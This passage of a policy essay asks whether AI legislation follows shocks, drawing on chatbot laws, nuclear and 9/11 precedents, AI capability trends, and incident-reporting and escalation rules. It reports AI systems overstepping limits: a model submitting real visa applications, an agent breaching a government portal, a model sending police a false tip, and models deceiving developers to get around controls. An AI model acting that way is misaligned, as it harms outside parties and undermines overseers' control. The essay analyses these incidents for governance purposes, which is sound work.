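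### Did the summer of 2026 help SB 813?

SB 813 is a useful test because it developed slowly but became law at a moment of alarm. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, and the state Senate passed it 31 to 7 on 27 January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*. The vote came more than two months before the Mythos announcement. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

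The two laws grew out of failed attempts to require AI audits. Drafts of at least four Californian AI bills in 2025, including SB 53, required independent audits, but all four lost the requirement in the legislature. Business groups argued that there were no agreed standards for AI audits and no rules to keep auditors competent and independent. McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan responded by proposing to create both. The committee's analysis of 1 July attributes the need for SB 813 to this history and to growing support for audits from companies and other governments. It predates the July break-ins and doesn't present the bill as a response to any single incident.

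McNerney did connect the law to recent events when Newsom signed it. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, quotes him as saying that people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI posed real threats to humanity. The legislature had already passed the bill by then, so Coxon's warning could have influenced only Newsom's decision. But the break-ins came early enough to affect the final votes in August.

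The bill seems to have become milder, not stricter, so the changes to it are not good evidence that the summer's events had influence. The July version set up a commission to write two levels of safety standards. The law as signed leaves the work to an existing state agency, and McNerney's office describes the result as voluntary and flexible. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor or contains the "kill switch" that was in SB 1047, as LaCasse points out in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The alarm may have made signing more attractive to a governor who had vetoed a tougher bill, but it probably wasn't necessary, because the bill was cheap and voluntary and had OpenAI's support.

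Newsom's next step looks much more like a response to shocks. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue. As with the 1962 drug law, a scare revived proposals that had failed earlier, although the order has not yet produced any rules.

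### Chatbots and young people

The chatbot laws have a more complicated history. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. Most people heard of the case only in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In September another family sued Character.AI over the death of a 13-year-old in Colorado almost two years earlier.

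California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after Garcia filed her lawsuit, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. Newsom signed it in October 2025, about 20 months after Setzer's death, a lag close to that of the Oil Pollution Act. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are artificial if users could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It was part of a wider package on children's online safety, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025).

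On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. He worried that it might amount to a total ban on children using companion chatbots. The Raine lawsuit, then less than two months old, had received heavy coverage, but vivid cases like it were enough to get only the milder bill enacted.

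State attorneys general separately took AI companies to court. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October (Tech Policy Press). Twelve states had already passed companion chatbot laws before the October suits, so those suits can't have prompted the laws, though they could still lead to stricter ones or to a settlement. Legislators also kept passing laws. On 10 September Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). New York's October law went further than its earlier one.

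The chatbot laws are best described as the product of a series of small focusing events, on top of a less visible build-up of harm. In these three cases, each death was sudden and affected a recognisable group, but it became public only when the family sued, four to 22 months later. The lawsuits were therefore the focusing events, and families and their lawyers chose when to file them. In this respect, the lawsuits resemble the newspaper story about thalidomide more than an oil spill.

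No single death seems to have been essential to the passage of companion chatbot laws. New York passed its first in May 2025, before the Raine lawsuit, and other states acted without a famous case of their own. If Garcia had never sued, another family would probably have done so within a year. But twelve states probably would not have legislated this quickly if they had seen only survey data about teenagers' growing dependence on chatbots. Those who expect gradual change are right that the pressure came from repeated ordinary cases, though legislators responded to named victims, as those who emphasise incidents argue.

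### Public opinion jumped once and then levelled off

Public concern might have gradually built pressure for all these laws. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
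| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points in eight months and then hardly changed for almost two years. The jump followed the spread of ChatGPT, and no AI disaster occurred in that period. It also coincided with the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, and with public warnings from well-known researchers, so we can't determine from the poll which of these mattered most.

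Concern was flat while New York and California were drafting their frontier-model laws, and Garcia's lawsuit didn't visibly raise it, so the timing doesn't fit a simple account in which rising concern produces laws. A high level of concern could still matter, because legislators can infer from it that an AI bill is unlikely to lose them votes. In the threshold model's terms, the 2023 jump may have raised the pressure permanently, and the states then took two years or more to respond. The survey question also measures only the balance of people's feelings, so someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and badly frightened in 2025 would have given the same answer both times. All five surveys predate the shocks of 2026, so they can't show whether those shocks changed opinion again.

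### Jobs

Job losses from AI have so far led to far fewer laws than chatbots have. A company that cuts staff usually has several reasons, so workers often can't show that AI cost them their jobs, and people who were never hired have no dismissal to complain about. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 employers that had filed had said yes.

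California has done the most. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws that require employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff and forbid them to rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Unions had demanded such rules, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) names no particular incident behind them. Newsom had also issued an order in May on preparing workers for disruption.

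Job losses, a gradual harm, have therefore produced binding rules. These rules govern how employers dismiss people and what they disclose, but they don't limit how many workers a company can replace, and they don't compensate those who lose their jobs. Their main effect may come later, if employers disclose AI layoffs more candidly than they have in New York. Legislators could then have reliable figures on those layoffs, just as regulators had evidence on lead from the survey of Americans' blood.

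## Whether a response to a shock fits the risk and comes in time

Most AI laws that governments have passed without a shock make companies disclose what they are doing without restricting it. A worse incident than any so far might persuade Congress to go further, but the new law could still address the wrong danger, or address the right one after AI had changed too much for the law to help.

### How rival explanations compete after a crisis

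Governments can draw different lessons from the same crisis. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), call the struggle over which lesson prevails a framing contest. Officials and their critics offer competing accounts of what caused the crisis and who was responsible, hoping to escape blame, gain political strength and promote policies they already favoured.

Drawing on 15 cases, Boin and colleagues describe three positions people can take after a shock. They can treat it as an unfortunate accident that requires no change in policy, as a threat to a sound policy, which they then defend, or as proof that the policy was faulty and that those responsible for it should go.

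People who agreed on every fact about July's Hugging Face breach could still want different responses. Someone who saw it as an unlucky test would ask OpenAI to isolate its test environments better. Someone who saw it as a threat to America's lead in AI would fund more defensive AI, and someone who saw it as a policy failure would limit frontier AI development.

The idea of a framing contest can seem to explain more than it does, because the winner is easy to name once a law has passed. A fairer test would record the competing accounts before the legislature chose between them, then check which one the law followed.

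### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. A very similar valve failure had happened at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned that operators might make this mistake, but the company never passed the warning to the utilities.

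Opponents of nuclear power thought the accident showed that the technology was too dangerous, and tens of thousands of them marched in Washington that May. The industry still draws the opposite lesson. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, the accident "validated the very conservative design principles of Western reactors", because it injured nobody. A presidential commission reported in October that the main problems lay with people and organisations, including poorly trained operators, confusing control rooms and a regulator that concentrated too much on equipment. It did not rule on whether nuclear power should continue.

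The commission's account largely shaped the new rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. These rules fitted the cause fairly well, probably in part because the investigators finished before the NRC settled on most of its permanent requirements.

People still argue about whether the safety rules that followed the Three Mile Island accident were worth their cost. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in which safety regulation suddenly and permanently became more intense. State and local commissions also became more likely to stop power companies from passing operating costs on to customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order design changes to half-built plants. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites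 a 2016 study of reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and later finished. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, a difference the article attributes to physical rework rather than financing.

The rules adopted after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident can't account for all of the increase in the cost of building nuclear plants, because costs were already rising before the accident. The last plants finished may also have had the most other problems. *Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on the New Nuclear* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that licensing became "overbearing" after the accident. It draws partly on interviews about the industry's view of the changes, and power companies know how much a rule costs them but not which accidents it prevented.

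The benefits are harder to measure because meltdowns are rare. No American commercial reactor has had one since. In 1980 the country's reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the power they were capable of, but by the early 2000s they produced about 90 per cent, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Not all of this improvement was due to the NRC, since better management and the industry's own inspections also contributed.

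A rule can suit the accident that prompted it and still increase other risks. If stricter rules slowed reactor construction, they probably led power companies to burn more coal, whose smoke kills people gradually rather than in a single incident. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. Similarly, strict rules for the AI models that companies sell might encourage them to keep their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders would find it harder to notice a problem.

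### September 11 and Hurricane Katrina

The United States reorganised its emergency management after September 11, but this response fitted the problem much less well. Birkland argues that the attacks revealed failures in intelligence gathering, military planning and immigration controls, but few in emergency management. Crews in New York and at the Pentagon coped reasonably well, and New York moved its emergency operations centre twice during the crisis.

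Congress nevertheless put FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into the new Department of Homeland Security. It left out the FBI and the CIA, which could do much more to prevent another attack. FEMA was politically weaker and less able to resist the move. President Bush had been reluctant to create the department, but gave in to political pressure. He signed the law in November 2002, two days before signing the one that set up the 9/11 Commission. Congress had therefore chosen its remedy well before the commission could report on the causes of the attacks.

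With the new emphasis on terrorism, federal grants bought local crews equipment for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Officials spread the grants widely for political fairness, so some small cities had plenty while New York and Washington went short. Congress also cut funding for reducing damage from future disasters and made local governments pay a larger share.

Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. The national plan for responding to disasters was only months old, and FEMA was no longer responsible for disaster preparedness. Congress returned that responsibility to FEMA in 2006.

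The response to September 11 was only one reason for the failures during Katrina. FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, New Orleans officials did not carry out their own emergency plan, and Birkland accepts that the storm might have overwhelmed even the better-run FEMA of the 1990s. Still, the reorganisation after the attacks left the country less ready for a kind of disaster it faced every year. When federal officials rewrote the national plan after Katrina, they tried to do so with almost no input from the state and local emergency managers who would have to carry it out.

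Security agencies could come to dominate AI policy. The White House has already put its AI task force under the director of national intelligence. Intelligence officials may be good at spotting foreign hackers, but they have less reason to look for chatbots that harm children or for a gradual loss of human influence.

### Why the same accident can lead to different rules

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan, found that responses varied widely. Some governments made cosmetic changes to hide inaction. Others demanded more transparency, strengthened incentives, reorganised agencies or tightened standards.

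In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) stress that some crises, possibly including Hurricane Katrina, produce no significant change in regulation. This doesn't contradict Birkland's account of the 2006 law, because Congress can reorganise an agency without changing the rules that builders and businesses must follow. The chapter also gives an example of major reform without a crisis, the American Acid Rain Program of 1990, which capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let companies trade permits. The book mostly covers cases in which some rules did change, so it is a better guide to the kinds of response than to how often governments respond.

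Governments' responses to the 2011 Fukushima accident show how much a country's existing debate can affect its response to a shock. Germany closed eight reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022, although its government had extended their lives only the previous year. American regulators let reactors keep running but ordered extra protection against floods and power cuts. German reactors faced no comparable danger from tsunamis, but the country had a large, decades-old anti-nuclear movement.

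The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear plant closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because fossil fuel plants replaced much of the lost power. If AI follows this pattern, the content of laws passed after a disaster will depend heavily on what each country already believed about AI.

### The case for waiting for evidence

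Some people would prefer that governments wait to regulate AI until they can see what harm it does. Legislators who write rules earlier have to guess which systems will be dangerous, and companies then spend money complying with rules based on bad guesses. The EU's experience supports this view, because its 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained little on the general-purpose models that dominated the debate two years later.

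Waiting also has a drawback, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is expensive.

Legislators acting in a hurry after a shock can also pass bad laws. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act 45 days after September 11. The government later relied on one section of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised this.

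But this is a better argument against waiting for a shock than against acting early, since legislatures hurry most after disasters. In a quiet year they can take their time and use evidence from tests, near misses and smaller harms. Regulators could have learned much of the lesson of Three Mile Island from the valve failure in Ohio, which did very little damage. Anyone who wants rules based on evidence should therefore want companies to report such failures and officials to investigate them.

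### Whether companies can regulate themselves

People who prefer self-regulation argue that companies understand their own systems better than officials do and can update their standards as fast as the technology changes. They can point to the inspection institute that American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island. It rated plants, and a poor rating could raise a company's insurance premiums. In a 1994 book, Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and AI companies may be in a similar position.

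The nuclear institute had two advantages that AI companies lack. The NRC could act against a plant that ignored the institute's advice. Power companies were also mostly regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned about safety without losing customers to a rival.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to artificial general intelligence to argue that a warning shot won't by itself slow competitors down. In a simplified version, let W be the value of winning the race, S the value of coming second, and D what a disaster would cost each competitor. Let p₁ be the chance of disaster if a company deploys its system first, and p₂ the chance if its rival does. The company's advantage from going first is

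(W − p₁D) − (S − p₂D) = W − S + (p₂ − p₁)D.

If the two chances are equal, D disappears, so a warning shot could convince everyone that a disaster would be terrible without changing anyone's reason to hurry.

A company that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's will want to go first even more if a warning shot raises its estimate of D, the harm from a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and the company puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent with its own system and 20 per cent with its rival's. If its estimate of D rises from 20 to 100, the advantage of going first rises from 12 to 20.

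The paper concludes that a warning shot will help only if it is severe enough to lead to liability rules or windfall clauses, which would require the winner to share its profits. The model assumes that if one company holds back, another will go ahead, so each company faces the disaster either way and its cost doesn't affect the decision. A liability payment does affect it, because the company that caused the disaster has to pay. But if a shock persuaded all the competitors to stop together, none of them would face the disaster, and its cost would matter a great deal. The argument is therefore stronger against leaving each company to restrain itself than against an enforceable agreement among them.

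### How far AI could advance during a lag

A law that fits the risk when legislators start drafting it may not fit by the time they pass it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress through "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the growth over a lag of m months would be

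growth = 2^(m ÷ 3.6).

The Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. That is long enough for the time horizon of AI models to double 4.7 times, or grow about 26-fold. The best public models now have a horizon of up to 27 hours, or between three and four working days. After another 17 months, the horizon would be about 700 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work.

| Response | Lag | Growth in time horizon over the same lag |
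|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order after Mythos | About 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Drug law after the thalidomide story | Just under 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Nuclear conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| Homeland Security Act after September 11 | 14½ months | 16 times |
| Oil Pollution Act after Exxon Valdez | 17 months | 26 times |
| Main safety rule after Deepwater Horizon | 6 years | About 1 million times |

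The trend becomes implausible if extended as far as the last row, which implies tasks that would take one person about 14,000 years. Growth of 26 times is much more believable, because similar growth has just happened. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and, 20 months later, at 27 hours, though it used harder tasks for the later figure.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent change would put growth over 17 months between about 20 and 38 times. The horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected every model equally would not change the growth rate.

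Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 26-fold increase in time horizon would therefore not necessarily mean that AI had become 26 times more capable, let alone 26 times more dangerous.

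AI also does worse on everyday work than on tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from two companies on how long a task models can complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area.

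AI models also show weak judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. But METR rated the newest models as borderline above its bar for this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Legislators worried about hacking should probably pay more attention to the faster trend, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked. The slower figures may be a better guide to when AI could run a company or a research programme on its own.

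Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main finding, which is that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 3.6-month doubling time may already reflect some of the acceleration. If it halved from here, growth over 17 months would be almost 700-fold.

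Oil tankers hardly changed between the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 and the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, so double hulls still made sense when Congress required them. Congress could even phase them in slowly, letting some tankers without full double hulls operate until 2015. An AI law with a similar delay would apply to systems that did not exist when the shock happened. A duty to report incidents or hire an auditor could still work, because it doesn't depend on what a model can do, but a list of dangerous abilities or a particular safety test could be out of date before the law took effect.

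### Faster responses and the powers they need

Presidents and agencies can act much faster than Congress. The June order came about two months after the Mythos announcement, but it relied on voluntary cooperation. The binding export controls that followed lasted only weeks.

Within about two months of the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered other reactors from the same designer to stay shut until their owners made changes. It could do this because Congress had given it power over reactors years earlier. No American agency has comparable power over frontier models, so the Commerce Department had to use export controls, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners, to deal with a model whose safeguards had failed.

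## Ways to act without waiting for a disaster

Governments can prepare for AI incidents, as Congress did for nuclear accidents. They can collect reports of small failures, set rules for adding them up, state a threshold that triggers duties or powers, and keep proposals ready for the next policy window.

### Learning from near misses

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Washington and narrowly cleared a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. After the crash, the government set up a confidential system for reporting near misses in aviation, which NASA has run since 1976. Officials can now learn from these reports that a procedure is dangerous before it causes a crash.

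AI has no widely adopted equivalent, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The closest American attempt is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies want developers to give an AI agent access only to what its task requires, assume that it will find weaknesses in its test environment, and be able to stop it quickly. After an incident, developers should preserve the evidence, check their containment before they restart the agent, and notify the government and anyone affected.

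*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the agencies want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president had told Congress that month that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems for this monitoring.

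The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

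*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems, so an ordinary cybersecurity report might well have left the episode out.

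The definition doesn't cover every AI harm. If an attacker tricks a model into misbehaving, the agencies treat the model's actions as instructed, so those actions don't count as the main cause of a control incident. A chatbot that slowly makes a teenager dependent on it probably wouldn't count either, because it stays within the limits its operator set.

Binding rules are even narrower. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

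According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and no AI breakout has clearly met it. From January, both states will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but the shorter deadline won't matter for events that companies don't have to report. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it is still unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach.

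California officials said the breach didn't meet their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research group GovAI. The brief recommends that governments also require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Those two changes would have covered the breach. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and somebody would have to check that they fixed it and share the lesson with the rest of the industry, which didn't happen with United's warning.

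Rules that cover only frontier developers will miss some dangerous systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Frontier companies would not be the first to see such a worm, so a reporting system also needs to let victims and outside researchers file reports.

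### Why companies may stay quiet

A candid report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer notes that this information would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Companies therefore have a reason to report late, vaguely or not at all. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised.

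One option is a safe harbour, which protects companies from some legal consequences of what they report. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours for AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy institute IAPS, suggests that developers could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

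A broad safe harbour would limit lawsuits like those by bereaved families, which did much to bring about the chatbot laws. A narrower one could keep the report out of court but let victims sue using other evidence. That would protect companies less, so they might still leave the most embarrassing details out of their reports.

Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports. A 72-hour deadline that starts on discovery would have shortened that delay by only a few days. Regulators would have to require better monitoring to shorten the time before discovery.

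A reporting law can also stall before it takes effect. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but in late September 2026 those operators were still waiting for the detailed rules (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

### Adding small incidents together

An aggregation rule requires a company to treat several related small incidents as one serious incident. The EU has had one for banks, insurers and other financial firms since its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply in January 2025. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), smaller computer failures count as one major incident, which the firm must report, if they meet three conditions:

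- they happened at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Those criteria include more than 100,000 affected clients and costs above €100,000. A failure of a critical service that exceeds both limits is a major incident. Suppose the same faulty update briefly disrupts a bank's payments three times in four months. Each failure affects a different 40,000 clients and costs €40,000, so none is a major incident on its own. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them.

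The rule depends on what counts as the same cause. A bank could avoid reporting by attributing each failure to something slightly different. For AI, a cause as broad as "the model gave bad advice" would group almost all failures together, while a cause specific to one conversation would group none. DORA also adds up failures only within a single firm, but similar chatbots from several companies may harm people in the same way.

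Which harms a rule counts also matters. A parallel rule from the European Union (2024) for cloud providers, social networks and some other digital businesses combines incidents only if together they meet a financial-loss test. The same rule for chatbots would miss most of the harm that led to the chatbot laws.

The AI Act has no such rule for small incidents, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that companies need not report incidents that aren't serious. The nearest equivalent in the act is a "widespread infringement", which can mean the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. But somebody has to show the practice is unlawful, and a harmful product may be legal.

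### Testing escalation criteria on ten AI incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight reporting criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, based partly on rules in health, finance and aviation. They tested whether the criteria would catch the intended incidents by applying them to ten documented cases and varying details, such as how many countries an incident affected, to see when the result would change.

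| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (countries need to coordinate) | Cyber-espionage by a Chinese-linked group using Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (countries should share information) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
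| Discard (no international response) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The discarded cases weren't necessarily minor. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and existing rules often exempt military systems. In the school shooting, AI might have provided a warning but didn't cause the attack, so the case failed the first criterion. Cases like that would need a separate duty to report threats.

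The Grok case shows how the criteria work. Thousands of users, acting independently, used Grok to make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. At the peak they made about 6,700 images an hour, enough to reach a million in just over six days.

| Criterion | Grok deepfakes |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Is this kind of incident excluded? | No |
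| 3. Does it need immediate escalation, as with help to make a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control? | No |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents? | Yes, so assess the images as a group |
| 5a. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Yes |
| 5b. Is the harm at least level 4 on a five-level scale? | Not for a single image (level 2 or 3), but yes for the group |
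| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | Yes, so escalate |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed for this result |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness? | Not needed for this result |

Without the fourth criterion, officials would have assessed millions of images individually and escalated none. SB 53 has no equivalent criterion.

The result is less secure than it looks in the table. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm from the images as a group at level 4 or 5, but they also report that the case scored only level 3 in each category of harm. Their scale has no way to combine moderate distress, loss of dignity and other harms into a severe total. An official who applied the scale literally would therefore not have escalated the case. It passed only because the researchers judged the overall harm to be severe.

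In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado compare their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and find four reasons why existing laws miss incidents. One is that the laws lack an aggregation rule. Another is that most triggers require confirmed harm, even though a developer whose model weights are stolen may never learn what the thieves did with them. They explain that by the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain it.

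Some triggers are also hard to apply under time pressure. Under the AI Act, a developer may have to decide whether an incident infringed EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could take lawyers months. The laws are also written for distinct events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be active.

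For these continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses. Companies would measure the harm in a standard way and report it when it rose abnormally. The choice of baseline would strongly affect what gets reported. Suppose a company must report any rise of more than 10 per cent over the previous quarter. If the harm grows by 5 per cent every quarter, it will more than double in four years without the company having to report it. If the rise were measured from a fixed baseline instead, the company would have to report it after two quarters. Even with a fixed baseline, setting a tolerance means accepting the starting level of harm, which may not be acceptable for some harms.

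Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would work in practice, and other assessors might have scored them differently. Almost all the cases were already notorious, so the study is better evidence of how laws miss serious incidents than of how many trivial ones the new criteria would escalate.

### Duties and powers that start at a threshold

A government or company can decide in advance what it will do when a model becomes dangerous enough, even if no incident has occurred. International health rules work this way for a few diseases. A country must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

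AI companies have voluntarily promised to notify governments based on test results, which can happen before anyone gets hurt. By July 2025 Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than its second level of protection, and Google had made a similar promise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

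China might adopt a similar approach. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending their four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. The authorities were still working out prevention and warning, and the paper suggests using companies' capability tests and pre-planned safeguards for those phases.

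Under the AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Officials can check the number of operations far more easily than whether a model is dangerous, but a smaller, more efficiently trained model could fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous.

Legislators can easily set a threshold too high. SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophic risk are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. They prefer DORA's approach, which combines several lower thresholds that a company can measure.

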